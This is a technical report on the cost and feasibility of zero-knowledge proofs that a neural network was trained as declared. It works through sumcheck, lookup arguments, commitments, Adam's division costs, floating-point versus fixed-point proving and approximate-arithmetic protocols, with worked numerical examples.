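# Cost and feasibility of zero-knowledge proofs of neural network training

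## What a zero-knowledge proof of training states and how it is built

A zero-knowledge proof of training is a cryptographic protocol that lets the developer of a machine-learning model convince an outsider that the model came from a declared training procedure, without revealing the model, the data or the records of the run. The developer is called the prover, and the outsider, perhaps a regulator, a customer or a rival company, is called the verifier. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a proof that a party has correctly trained a committed model on a committed dataset, which reveals nothing further about either. The developer commits to the model and the data by publishing a short cryptographic fingerprint of each, which fixes them in advance.

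A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations whose result depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, that are adjusted during training. In each training step, the computer runs the network on a batch of examples (the forward pass), calculates how the error would change with each weight (the backward pass, which yields the gradients), and changes every weight slightly (the update). Training a large language model repeats this step many thousands of times on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

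Outsiders see almost nothing of how a model is trained. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) notes that verifiers often may not examine the weights and training data, because these are the developer's intellectual property. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the public then has only a model card (the developer's own description) or an online interface. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) traces the conflict to regulation, because laws such as the European Union's AI Act push towards audits and the review of technical documents, while companies want to keep models and data private. An auditor with full access could resolve the conflict if both sides trusted one, and secure hardware could resolve it for anyone who trusts the chip vendor. A zero-knowledge proof requires neither kind of trust, but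 the developer must do a great deal of extra computation.

### Four properties, in one example

Suppose a developer declares a network architecture, a random seed for the starting weights, a learning rate, an order for reading the data and a total of 1,000 training steps. The developer then publishes one commitment to the dataset and one to the final weights. The statement to prove is that running the declared procedure on the committed dataset produces the committed weights. The witness is all the private data that the proof must account for: the training examples, the weights after each step, the gradients, and the activations, which are the intermediate values inside the network.

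Completeness means that a developer who did all this honestly can produce a proof that the verifier will accept. Soundness means that if the developer stopped after 900 steps, swapped the dataset or committed to weights from somewhere else, the verifier will accept with only negligible probability. Most practical systems are what cryptographers call arguments, which offer a slightly weaker form of soundness. False "proofs" may exist, but finding one would take exorbitant computing power (Thaler, 2022, *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*).

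For training, soundness must also guarantee that the prover knows a suitable dataset, not just that one exists. Some commitment schemes hide their contents so completely that, in principle, any dataset could correspond to a given commitment, so proving that a suitable one exists would show almost nothing. *ZKBoost* (2026), a protocol for ensembles of decision trees, therefore requires that anyone who outputs a valid proof must "know" a dataset and a model that the declared algorithm derives from it.

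Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the statement. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets out the formal definition, which uses a simulator, an efficient program that never sees the witness yet produces conversations that no efficient test can tell from real ones. The verifier could therefore have produced alone anything it could extract from the real conversation. The statement is still public. In the example, anyone can read the architecture, the learning rate and the number of steps, so a developer who wants to keep these secret has to leave them out of the statement or find a way to prove it with them hidden.

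A proof is succinct if its size and the time to check it grow more slowly than the computation. Succinctness is independent of zero knowledge, and a succinct proof without zero knowledge may leak facts about the weights. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, observe that people who work on cryptocurrencies often label proofs "ZK" when they are merely succinct, so the label alone does not show whether a benchmark includes the overhead of hiding the weights.

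### Five statements that are easy to confuse

Papers in this field use "verifiable training" and "proof of training" for claims of very different strength.

| Statement | What a valid proof establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Correct forward pass | The committed weights give this output on this input | Where the weights came from |
| Correct training step | One forward pass, one backward pass and one update turned the old committed weights into the new ones | Every step before and after |
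| Correct whole run (a full proof of training) | The declared procedure, from the declared start and on the committed data, ends in the committed weights | Where the data came from, and what else the developer trained |
| Outcome proof | The finished model has a property, such as a given loss (average error) on test data | How the developer trained it |
| Compute-threshold statement | Training used at most, or at least, a stated number of operations | Whether the model meets any other standard |

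The surveys classify these proofs differently. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) separates verifiable training, testing and inference (the use of a finished model). *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) also separates training from inference, and adds a class for proofs that certify some property of training without covering all of its arithmetic. Neither survey has a separate class for claims about the amount of compute.

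Although the "PoT" in *zkLLMPoT* stands for "proof of training", Liang and colleagues leave the backward pass and the update out of what they prove. Theirs is an outcome proof. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then picks test sequences, and the developer proves what loss the committed weights reach on them. The commitment must come first because a developer who had seen the sequences could tune the model to fit them. Because the proof covers only an evaluation of the finished model, its cost does not depend on how long training lasted. An outcome proof can show that a model meets a standard, but not what the developer did to get it, and it would be just as valid if the developer had trained the model on forbidden data or stolen it.

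The proof must also show that the correct steps form one correct run. The weights and any running averages that the update rule keeps must pass unchanged from one step to the next. The first weights must match the declared start, and every batch must come from the committed dataset in the declared order. Commitments link the steps, because the verifier can check that the commitment at the end of one step matches the one at the start of the next. Abbaszadeh and colleagues also compose the step proofs recursively, so that each new proof also verifies the earlier ones. The final proof then stays the same size however many steps the run had.

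Even a full proof of training starts from the commitment to the data, so a verifier who wants to know whether the data were lawful or complete needs separate evidence. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) excludes from its threat model attacks in which the developer forges or freely chooses the dataset, and describes this as consistent with earlier work on proofs of training.

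A full proof fixes the number of operations in the declared procedure, so it largely supports a claim that training used at least a given amount of compute. It cannot by itself establish an upper limit, which a legal compute threshold would require, because a proof about one computation cannot show that no others took place. The verifier would also have to know that no undeclared earlier run supplied the starting weights and that nothing relevant ran on other machines.

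### From training code to constraints

A layer with two inputs and two outputs is enough to show how the construction works. The inputs are 1.5 and −0.5. The weights are 0.5 and 1.0 for the first output, and −0.25 and 0.75 for the second. For each output, the layer multiplies the inputs by their weights, adds the products, and applies ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

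The prover first converts everything to fixed-point arithmetic, that is, to scaled integers. With a scale of 4, each number becomes a count of quarters: the inputs become 6 and −2, the weights 2 and 4 for the first output and −1 and 3 for the second. The products are

6 × 2 + (−2) × 4 = 4, and 6 × (−1) + (−2) × 3 = −12.

A quarter times a quarter is a sixteenth, so these stand for 0.25 and −0.75, the same results the original decimals give. The prover divides by 4 to return to quarters and gets 1 and −3. After ReLU, the layer's outputs are 1 and 0. The division is exact here, but it usually leaves a remainder. The prover must then also show that the remainder lies between 0 and 3, because otherwise the prover could change the result at will.

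This conversion limits what a proof can establish. Graphics processors train networks in floating-point arithmetic, but the provers that Xia and colleagues measured work on integer or fixed-point versions, which round differently. A developer who trains in floating point and proves in fixed point has proved a slightly different computation from the one that ran, and the two sets of weights can diverge over many steps. A strict full proof of training therefore requires the run to use the arithmetic that the proof describes.

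The integers then become elements of a finite field, which consists of the numbers from 0 to *p* − 1 for some prime *p*, with all arithmetic modulo *p*. With *p* = 101, for example, −2 becomes 99 and −12 becomes 89. Addition, multiplication and division (except by zero) all work in this field, and equations over it have the algebraic properties that the later steps need. The prime has to be large enough that no value in an honest computation wraps around and gets confused with another. Liang and colleagues use a prime of about 2²⁵⁵, and some newer systems use fields of 31 to 64 bits.

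The layer is now a list of constraints, which are equations between field elements. Each output before scaling equals a sum of products and also equals four times the scaled value plus a remainder. Each final output is the ReLU of a scaled value. Any set of numbers that satisfies all the constraints is a correct execution of the layer, and the prover must show that it has such a set.

Before proving anything, the prover commits to the witness. In the scheme that Liang and colleagues adopt, the prover arranges the values in rows, multiplies each value in a row by its own fixed public point on an elliptic curve, and adds the results together with a random multiple of one extra point. The sum is the row's fingerprint. It is binding because finding different values with the same sum would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. The random term makes it hiding. Without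 that term, an auditor who suspected a particular row could compute its fingerprint and confirm the guess, which is practical because fixed-point weights take few possible values. Other systems build the fingerprint from hash functions. In either case, the prover can later open the commitment by proving what the committed data yield at one chosen point while the rest stays hidden.

### Checking a sum without adding it up

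Most of the constraints in a neural network are sums of products. The sumcheck protocol lets a verifier check a very large sum while evaluating the summed expression only once, at a random point. MIT's *SumCheck* (2026), a set of lecture notes, uses the polynomial *f*(*x*, *y*) = *x* + *y* modulo 7. Its values at the four combinations of 0 and 1 sum to 0 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. The table shows an honest prover, who claims the sum is 4, and a dishonest one, who claims it is 5. In both cases, the verifier draws the random numbers 5 and then 3.

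| Move | Claimed sum 4 (true) | Claimed sum 5 (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Prover sends a polynomial in *x*, supposedly *f*(*x*, 0) + *f*(*x*, 1) | 2*x* + 1 | 3*x* + 1 |
| Verifier adds its values at 0 and 1 | 1 + 3 = 4, matches | 1 + 4 = 5, matches |
| Verifier draws *x* = 5; the value there is the new claim | 11, which is 4 | 16, which is 2 |
| Prover sends a polynomial in *y*, supposedly *f*(5, *y*) | *y* + 5 | 2*y* |
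| Verifier adds its values at 0 and 1 | 5 + 6 = 11, which is 4, matches | 0 + 2 = 2, matches |
| Verifier draws *y* = 3 | 8, which is 1 | 6 |
| Verifier computes *f*(5, 3) = 8, which is 1 | Accepts | Rejects |

The dishonest prover passes every intermediate check and fails the last. The correct first-round polynomial, 2*x* + 1, adds up to 4, so a prover who claims 5 must send a different one. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, and these meet at *x* = 0. If the verifier had drawn 0, the false claim would have turned into a true one and the verifier would have accepted it. The prover gets a second chance in the next round, if the verifier draws *y* = 5. Its overall odds are 1/7 + 6/7 × 1/7 = 13/49, or about 27%. This is just under the general bound in the MIT notes, which is the number of variables times the degree, divided by the size of the field, or 2/7 here.

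Odds like that would be useless in practice, but a larger field improves them. Liang and colleagues use a field of about 2²⁵⁵ elements and put the chance of cheating in any single sumcheck below 2⁻²⁴⁸. The number of rounds stays small even for large sums. The verifier checks a sum over thirty variables, which has more than a billion terms, in thirty rounds.

In the small layer, the prover claims that the products before scaling are 4 and −12. Instead of checking them separately, the verifier treats them as the values of the line 4 − 16*u* at *u* = 0 and *u* = 1, and evaluates the line at a random point. At *u* = 3, its value is −44. Combining the weights in the same way turns those for the first input, 2 and −1, into −7, and those for the second, 4 and 3, into 1. If the outputs are right, 6 × (−7) + (−2) × 1 must equal −44, and it does. If the prover had altered either output, the line would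 be different, and it would match the correct one at the random point with a probability of at most 1 in 101.

That last equation is a sum of two terms, so sumcheck needs only one round. The prover sends the polynomial (6 − 8*t*)(−7 + 8*t*), whose values at 0 and 1 are −42 and −2. The verifier draws *t* = 5, where the value is −34 × 33. This leaves two claims to check, that the line through the inputs has the value −34 at that point and that the table of weights has the value 33. The verifier cannot check them with sumcheck because it does not have the inputs or the weights. The prover opens the commitment to prove the claim about the weights. In a deeper network, the claim about the inputs is also a claim about the previous layer's outputs, so the procedure repeats backwards through the layers until it reaches the data.

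Sumcheck alone does not keep the witness secret, and its proofs are not short relative to the witness. ZKProof (2020), a body that works on standards for these proofs, explains that researchers achieved both secrecy and short proofs by combining sumcheck with commitments. Liang and colleagues, for instance, add random masks to the polynomials that the prover sends, because the unmasked polynomials in the example above would reveal information about the weights. The Fiat–Shamir transform replaces the verifier's random draws with the output of a hash function applied to the messages exchanged so far. The prover can then write the whole exchange into one file that anyone can check later.

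### The activation, the backward pass and the final check

ReLU does not fit this scheme, because switching between keeping a value and replacing it with zero takes many additions and multiplications to express. The prover uses a lookup argument instead. For scaled values from −4 to 3, a public table lists the eight permitted pairs of input and output: (−4, 0), (−3, 0) and so on up to (3, 3). The layer used (1, 1) and (−3, 0), and the prover must show that both are in the table.

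The verifier draws a random number *r*, and each pair becomes the single number input + *r* × output. With *r* = 10, the honest pairs become 11 and −3, which both appear among the table rows converted the same way. A forged pair such as (−3, 2) would become 17, which does not. To test a long list at once, the verifier draws another random number β. The prover shows that the sum of 1/(β + value) over all the values in the list equals the same kind of sum over the table, with each row weighted by how often the network used it. Both sides are large sums, so sumcheck applies again. The verifier builds the table independently, because a prover who could choose the table could choose the activation function. Softmax, which turns attention scores into proportions inside a language model, needs exponentials over too wide a range for a single table. Liang and colleagues split each score into digits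 and give each digit that affects the output its own small table.

Proving a training step requires the same kinds of checks for the backward pass and the weight update. The backward pass through this layer adds two matrix products, one for the gradients of the weights and one for the gradients passed to the previous layer, plus a lookup for where ReLU sets the gradient to zero. The update subtracts a multiple of each weight's gradient from that weight. Liao and colleagues build proofs of these steps for LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the base model fixed.

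The outsider can verify the proof without the witness by replaying the sumcheck rounds, rebuilding the public tables, checking the openings against the commitments, and checking that the claim leaving each layer is the same as the claim entering the next.

### Counting training compute and the cost of a proof

Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in a run. In a dense model, where every weight takes part in processing every token, the forward pass costs about two operations per weight and token: one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass has two matrix products for each one in the forward pass, so it costs about four. Hence the usual approximation

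training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where the parameters are the weights. A model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens takes about 6 × 7 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹² = 8.4 × 10²² FLOP. If each batch holds 4 million tokens, the run has 500,000 steps of roughly 1.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and a full proof has to cover every one of them.

The rule omits the comparisons between tokens in attention, which grow with the length of the text, and any activations that the developer recomputes to save memory. If a model uses only some of its weights for each token, only those weights count. LoRA needs no gradients for the frozen weights themselves, so its factor is closer to 4 than 6. These conventions are harmless in an estimate, but anyone who wants to prove that a run stayed under a limit has to settle them beforehand.

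Overhead is the time it takes to prove a computation divided by the time it takes to run it without a proof on the same hardware. A step that runs in 0.2 seconds and takes 200 seconds to prove has an overhead of 1,000, about the level that Xia and colleagues report for single LoRA steps. A slow implementation of the plain step lowers the ratio without making the prover faster. The ratio also depends on what counts as proving. Liang and colleagues time the commitment to the weights separately because the developer makes it once per finished model and reuses it in later audits. In a full proof of training, that saving mostly disappears because every step produces new weights. Only the commitment to a frozen base model, as in LoRA, can be reused across steps. According to *Sum-check Is All You Need* (Thaler, 2025), a prover's work consists mainly of committing to data and proving that the committed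 data are well-formed, so whether commitment time is counted matters even more.

The developer bears the proving time, while everyone who wants to check the proof has to deal with its size and the verification time. Verification can be much faster than proving. Abbaszadeh and colleagues report 15 minutes of proving per step and 130 milliseconds of verification. But with one interactive protocol in Liang and colleagues' comparison, the verifier has to stay online for the full 100 hours that the prover needs, and there is no proof that a third party could examine afterwards.

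Too little memory can prevent a proof altogether, whereas slow hardware only delays it. The witness is far larger than the model. For one LoRA step on a model with 7 billion parameters, Xia and colleagues cite allocations totaling about 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory. The job fits on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory only because the prover handles one layer at a time.

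## What theory says about the cost of proving a training step

The overhead of proving a training step depends on how much of each kind of operation the step contains. Proving a large matrix product can take about as long as computing it, while a single division can require dozens of constraints. The mix of operations changes with the width of the network, the length of the text and the rule for updating the weights.

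### Matrix products

Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices *A* and *B* the ordinary way takes about 2*n*³ operations, because each of the *n*² entries of the product *C* is a sum of *n* products. The prover can show that *C* is correct with extra work of order *n*², using a version of sumcheck that Justin Thaler published in 2013. This version extends the method used for the small layer, where the verifier merged two outputs into one number by evaluating a line at a random point.

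The verifier draws random numbers that fix one coefficient for each row of *C* and one for each column. Multiplying each entry of *C* by its row and column coefficients and adding up the results gives a single number. If *C* is incorrect, this number differs from the one *AB* would give, except with negligible probability. The prover can compute the number for *AB* without *C* by combining the rows of *A* using the row coefficients and the columns of *B* using the column coefficients. This gives two vectors of length *n*, and their inner product is the number for *AB*. The inner product is a sum of *n* terms, so sumcheck reduces it in log₂ *n* rounds to one claim about *A* and one about *B*, and the prover proves both by opening commitments.

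For *n* = 8,192, computing the product takes 2 × 8,192³ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹² operations. Each matrix has 8,192² ≈ 6.7 × 10⁷ entries, a factor of 2*n* = 16,384 fewer. The proof takes about one pass over each of *A*, *B* and *C*, or 2.0 × 10⁸ field multiplications. The ratio of operations in the product to multiplications in the proof doubles when *n* doubles, because each entry of *A* is used in *n* multiplications to compute the product but in only about one to prove it.

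Slow field arithmetic cancels part of this advantage. Multiplying two 256-bit field elements takes roughly 300 ordinary integer instructions. Xia and colleagues measured a limit of about 10¹³ such instructions a second on Nvidia's A100 processor, while Nvidia rates the same chip at about 3 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations a second for matrix products. One field multiplication therefore takes about as long as 10,000 of the 16-bit operations being proved. The table applies that rate to three sizes.

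| *n* | Operations in the product (2*n*³) | Field multiplications in the proof (3*n*²) | Proof time ÷ product time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 4.2 × 10⁶ | 4.9 × 10⁴ | 120 |
| 1,024 | 2.1 × 10⁹ | 3.1 × 10⁶ | 15 |
| 8,192 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 2.0 × 10⁸ | 1.8 |

These are rough estimates that leave out the commitments and assume both computations run at full speed. The matrices in real layers are also rarely square. Multiplying an *a* × *b* matrix by a *b* × *c* matrix takes 2*abc* operations, and the proof takes about *ab* + *bc* + *ac* multiplications, so the smallest of the three dimensions limits the gain. The large weight matrices of a language model, applied to thousands of tokens at once, come close to the last row of the table. The products inside attention, where each head typically works with vectors of about 128 numbers, are closer to the first row.

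Even so, the estimates are far below the overhead of about 1,000 for single LoRA steps, so most of that overhead probably comes from other parts of the proof. The amount of work sumcheck requires from the prover also depends on the computation being proved. *Speeding Up Sum-Check Proving (Extended Version)* (Dao, DeStefano et al., 2026) describes this work as a concrete bottleneck, especially in zero-knowledge virtual machines, which prove the execution of ordinary programs. Matrix products suit sumcheck unusually well because every term in the sum has just two factors.

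### Freivalds' check

A much older method, which Rūsiņš Freivalds devised in the 1970s, also checks a matrix product with work of order *n*², and it needs no proof. To check a claim that *AB* = *C*, the verifier draws a random vector *r*, computes *Br* and then *A*(*Br*), and compares this with *Cr*. Suppose *A* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but someone claims 51 instead of 50. With *r* = (2, 3), *Br* is (28, 38) and *A*(*Br*) is (104, 236), while the claimed matrix gives (104, 239). The check would have missed the error only if the second entry of *r* had been 0. Over a field with *p* elements, a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/*p*.

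For *n* = 8,192, the three matrix-vector products take about 2.0 × 10⁸ multiplications, as many as the sumcheck proof. The check requires no commitments, and the verifier can use ordinary integer arithmetic if the matrices hold integers. But the verifier has to read *A*, *B* and *C* in full, and these are the weights and activations that the developer wants to hide. The party that supplies *C* must also not know *r* before supplying it, or it could choose an error that the check would miss.

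Freivalds' check therefore suits an auditor who has access to the run, but it can also be part of a proof. *Spain* (DeStefano, Golub and colleagues, 2026), a prover for numerical computations, uses constraints for the check instead of for the product. The number of constraints then grows with *n*² instead of *n*³, although the prover still has to multiply the matrices to find *C*. Thaler's protocol can be read as a Freivalds check from both sides, in which commitment openings replace the verifier's access to the matrices.

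### What remains after the matrix products

In ordinary execution, matrix products account for nearly all the arithmetic, and operations on individual values (activation functions, normalization, rounding) add little. But once proving the matrix products takes only a few field multiplications per entry, any other work the prover does on every value takes at least as much computation.

Number size affects both the speed of proving and the memory it needs. AI processors get their speed from multiplying 8-bit and 16-bit numbers in dedicated matrix units, called tensor cores on Nvidia's chips. Provers that use elliptic curves work with elements of about 256 bits, so a 16-bit activation takes up 16 times as much memory once it becomes a field element. According to Xia and colleagues, provers on graphics processors run almost entirely on the integer units, and until very recently they left the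 tensor cores idle. Fields of 31 to 64 bits fit the integer units much better. However, a random challenge from a 31-bit field gives a cheating prover at least about a one in two billion chance of success, which is too high if the prover can make many attempts. Provers over small fields therefore draw their challenges from a larger extension field, so part of the arithmetic again uses larger numbers.

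Lookups add work for every non-linear operation. A model with 7 billion parameters, 32 layers and 32 attention heads per layer computes 32 × 32 × 2,048² ≈ 4.3 × 10⁹ attention scores when it reads 2,048 tokens, and it masks about half of them because a token may not attend to later ones. The matrix products involve on the order of 10¹³ multiplications, or thousands per score, so the exponentials in softmax barely slow ordinary execution. In a proof, however, each score may need several lookups. The number of scores grows with the square of the text length, while work on the weight matrices grows linearly. Normalization needs far fewer difficult operations, with one inverse square root per token each time it is applied. But it also rescales every activation, and the prover must show that the remainder from each rescaling is in range.

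Simpler activation functions may not make a training step much easier to prove. Jo (2026) argues in *A Separation Principle for Lookup-Based zkML* that, in one family of lookup arguments, the work per lookup depends only on which table rows the prover uses, not on the values in the table. A function's mathematical structure, such as symmetry or a low degree, can then reduce only a secondary part of the work, which the prover does once per proof. A designer can still change the number of lookups and the width of the table's index, which is the number of bits of precision in each input. Jo's argument covers "one-hot" lookups, in which the prover commits to a vector that marks the chosen row, and other lookup arguments may behave differently.

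The prover must also commit to most of these values. With sumcheck, it can sometimes avoid a commitment by passing a claim about a layer's input back to the layer before it. But it has to commit to anything that does not follow from earlier values by addition and multiplication alone, including rounded results, remainders, lookup outputs and counts of how often each table row was used. Xia and colleagues cite a hash-based scheme that took 463 seconds on a high-end server CPU to commit to and prove a single polynomial with 2²⁸ coefficients, which is the number of values in four 8,192 × 8,192 matrices.

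Finally, the prover spends time moving data. Matrix multiplication is fast partly because the processor can use each number many times after loading it from memory. In a proof, the processor uses each number in only a few operations before it has to load the next. The prover generates the witness, commits to it, and later loads it again to answer opening queries. If the witness does not fit in the processor's memory, every stage adds transfers to and from the host computer. Measurements by Xia and colleagues show that the largest source of overhead in practice varies with the prover and the input length.

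### What training adds to a forward pass

The backward pass adds two matrix products for each one in the forward pass. Suppose a linear layer multiplies its activations *X*, with one row per token, by its weights *W*, and let *G* be the gradient with respect to the result. The two added products are *X*ᵀ*G*, the gradient for the weights, and *GW*ᵀ, the gradient passed to the previous layer (the raised T means that rows and columns are swapped). Each takes as many operations as the forward product. Sumcheck applies to both, so training roughly triples both the matrix arithmetic and the work of proving it, and the ratio of proving work to arithmetic stays about as favorable as it is for inference.

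The gradients also enlarge the witness, and the prover must keep the activations from the forward pass until the backward pass has used them.

Non-linear functions appear a second time through their derivatives. ReLU's derivative depends only on the sign of the input, which the forward pass has already established. Smooth activation functions need another table. Softmax needs no new exponentials, but if *p*ᵢ are its outputs and *g*ᵢ the incoming gradients, the gradient for each score is

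*p*ᵢ × (*g*ᵢ − Σⱼ *p*ⱼ*g*ⱼ).

This requires more multiplications for each of the billions of scores, and in fixed-point arithmetic the results need rescaling and range checks. The derivative of normalization similarly combines several averages over each token's activations.

The update is cheap to prove for plain gradient descent, which requires one multiplication and one rounding per weight. Developers usually train language models with Adam or a close variant, which keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient (*m*) and one of its square (*v*). Leaving out a correction for the first steps, the update is

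new weight = old weight − learning rate × *m* / (√*v* + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Each weight therefore needs a square root and a division at every step.

DeStefano and colleagues explain why division takes so many constraints in a finite field. The prover supplies a quotient and a remainder, and one constraint checks that the quotient times the divisor, plus the remainder, equals the number being divided. The prover must also show that the remainder is smaller than the divisor, but a finite field has no ordering. Provers usually handle this by splitting a difference into bits and proving that each bit is 0 or 1, which takes *k* + 1 constraints for *k*-bit numbers. Division requires two such comparisons in addition to the first constraint, for a total of 67 constraints with 32-bit numbers. For a model with 7 billion weights, the divisions in a single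 Adam update would take 4.7 × 10¹¹ constraints, almost 900 times the 2²⁹ that DeStefano and colleagues give as the usual limit for one machine. Lookups reduce this number by checking many bits at once, and a prover can split the work into parts. Plain gradient descent would avoid the divisions, but the developer would have to switch optimizers for the sake of the proof.

Inference provers save work by committing to a model's weights once, and they can also merge the openings of those weights across proofs for several requests. In training, both savings are possible only for the frozen base model in LoRA, because the trained weights change at each step. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, rank-8 LoRA trains two narrow matrices with 65,536 values in total, 256 times fewer than the 16.8 million in the full matrix. Only these two matrices need a new commitment after each step.

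In full training with Adam, every step changes each weight and its two running averages, so the prover must commit to 21 billion new values per step for a model with 7 billion weights. Elliptic-curve commitments let the prover subtract the commitment to an update from the commitment to the old weights to get a valid commitment to the new ones. This saves little, because the update contains as many values as the weights do and committing to it takes about as much work. Large batches make these commitments a smaller share of the total work, because the prover commits to the new weights once per step, while the work on activations and attention scores grows with the number of tokens.

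### Floating-point runs and fixed-point proofs

All these costs are for proving fixed-point arithmetic, so most provers certify a recomputation of the training step rather than the floating-point step the developer's processors ran. The numerical difference between the two may be too small to matter for a single inference request, but it can grow over a training run.

Floating-point results are not fully reproducible. In 32-bit floating point, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format cannot represent 100,000,001 and rounds it down. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues point out in *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* that programmers typically cannot control the order in which a graphics processor adds numbers in parallel, so the same program can give different results on identical hardware. A proof of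 the exact floating-point run would also have to record the order of every addition.

One way to close the gap is to prove each floating-point operation as the hardware performs it, including the alignment of the two numbers and the rounding of the result. The prover then loses the main advantage of sumcheck. If the processor rounds after each addition, an entry of a matrix product is no longer an exact sum of products, so each of the 2*n*³ operations needs its own constraints. For GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, DeStefano and colleagues estimated that encoding floating-point logic for one forward pass over 32 tokens would take 22.6 billion constraints and, by extrapolation, 45 hours of proving on a single processor thread. By their figures, the proving would take more than two million times as long as the plain computation on the same machine.

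Another solution is to train in integers from the start. Integer addition gives the same result in any order, and the values computed during training could go directly into the witness. The numbers must be small enough to fit in the proof system's field. With 8-bit integers, each product is at most 2¹⁴ in size, so a sum of 8,192 products stays within 2²⁷ and fits in a 31-bit field. The weight gradient *X*ᵀ*G* is harder because its sums run over all the tokens in the batch. With 4 million tokens (about 2²²), they can reach 2³⁶, so the prover must either use a larger field or split the sum.

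Precision is a more serious obstacle. Suppose a fixed-point format stores numbers in steps of 1/65,536, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. A gradient of 0.001 multiplied by a learning rate of 0.0001 gives an update of 10⁻⁷, which rounds to zero, so the weight doesn't change. The developer can store the weights at a finer scale or round at random so that small updates are preserved on average. But finer numbers take more work to prove, and random rounding requires the proof to fix the source of randomness. Xia and colleagues note that 12-bit integer-only quantization closely preserves the output of small language models in inference. They list as an open question whether formats that suit proofs also preserve accuracy in training.

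### Proving that a result is approximately right

A third possibility is to prove that a result is close enough to the exact one, without specifying how the computer rounded along the way. Bitan and colleagues presented a version of sumcheck that does this at EUROCRYPT 2026. It works with real or complex numbers instead of a finite field, and in each round the verifier accepts if the two sides of the equation being checked agree within a tolerance.

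Classical sumcheck relies on the fact that two different lines meet in at most one point, but they can be approximately equal at many points. If two lines meet at one end of an interval and are Δ apart at the other, they are within Δ/10 of each other on a tenth of the interval. A cheating prover therefore has a one in ten chance of shrinking its error tenfold in a round, and it can try this again each round until the error falls within the tolerance. Bitan and colleagues limit this attack with the Remez inequality, which implies that a low-degree polynomial that is large somewhere on a domain can be small on only a limited part of it.

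For complex numbers, their theorem bounds the probability that the verifier accepts a claim whose error is greater than Δ by

*vd*/|*S*| + 2ᵛ × (*v*δ/Δ)^(1/*c*).

Here *v* is the number of variables in the sum, *d* is the degree of the polynomial in each variable, |*S*| is the number of points from which the verifier draws its challenges, and δ is the tolerance. The constant *c* is about 2*d*. The first term comes from classical sumcheck, and the second bounds the chance that the error shrinks from Δ to δ.

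Δ must be far larger than δ. For the inner product of two vectors with 2³⁰ entries, Bitan and colleagues calculate that Δ must be 2¹¹¹ times δ to reduce the chance of wrongly accepting to one half. With a factor of 2²²⁷ and enough challenge points, that chance falls below 2⁻³⁰. The verifier is guaranteed to accept an honest prover only if the prover's claim is accurate to about δ. A sum that a graphics processor computed in 16-bit arithmetic would be much less accurate than that, so the prover would have to recompute it with hundreds of bits of precision to prove a much weaker statement about its accuracy.

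These figures assume that the prover and verifier interact. After the Fiat–Shamir transform, a cheating prover can try many messages in each round until one produces a favorable challenge, and the relevant bound becomes *d*/|*S*| + 2 × (δ/Δ)^(1/*vd*). In the same example, Δ would have to be 2²⁴⁶⁰ times δ to bring the second term down to 2⁻⁴⁰. Bitan and colleagues estimate that exact arithmetic over the real numbers requires on the order of *vdλ* bits for *λ* bits of security, or 2,400 in this case, so the approximate protocol would no longer need less precision than exact arithmetic. They conjecture that running many copies in parallel would restore security without longer numbers. They leave a suitable commitment scheme, an implementation and the extension from single sums to whole circuits for later work.

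*Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extends this to circuits arranged in layers, where each gate adds or multiplies two values from the layer before. For any error Δ the verifier wants to exclude, the theorem gives a smaller error Δ₀. The verifier always accepts an honest prover whose claimed output is within Δ₀ of the exact one, and it rejects any output more than Δ away, except with a small probability that the two sides choose in advance. The theorem gives no guarantee for errors between Δ₀ and Δ.

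The main difficulty was that the usual protocol for circuits merges two claims about a layer into one at a random point on a line, while the error bounds hold only on the unit circle, the complex numbers of absolute value 1. Das and colleagues combine the claims in a way that keeps every evaluation point on the circle. They also set the tolerances by working backwards from the input, so that a large error in the output remains detectable at every layer. The precision that suffices for their proof grows roughly in proportion to the circuit's depth.

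For a circuit with *S* gates, the honest prover computes its messages in about *S* log *S* operations, in addition to evaluating the circuit. This is efficient for a general circuit but not for a large matrix product. With *n* = 8,192, the product has about 2⁴⁰ gates, so the bound is some 40 times the number of operations in the product, before any constant factor. The gates can only add and multiply, so a developer would also have to replace ReLU, softmax and the divisions in Adam with polynomial approximations. Das and colleagues also describe a zero-knowledge version, though neither protocol is a working prover for training. In the zero-knowledge version, communication grows nearly in proportion to the size of the private input, which for a training step includes all the weights.

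*Spain*, by DeStefano and colleagues, is a working prover built on a related idea. Its constraints need to hold only within a small tolerance, so it can express a division or a square root as a single constraint. For the same GPT-2 forward pass, it needed 42 million constraints and took 750 seconds, compared with the estimated 45 hours for full floating-point logic. A specialized fixed-point prover for GPT-2 took 64 seconds. *Spain* still uses wide arithmetic, running the model in 128-bit floating point and then converting the values to integers of 256 bits or more. It does not hide the witness, and none of its benchmarks involves training.

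Tolerance also becomes a security problem over a long training run. If the verifier accepts an error of 10⁻⁹ in each weight at every step, a dishonest developer can push all the errors in a chosen direction. After 500,000 steps, each weight could be off by as much as 5 × 10⁻⁴, even if later steps do not amplify the shift. An exact fixed-point proof prevents this because each step has only one correct result.

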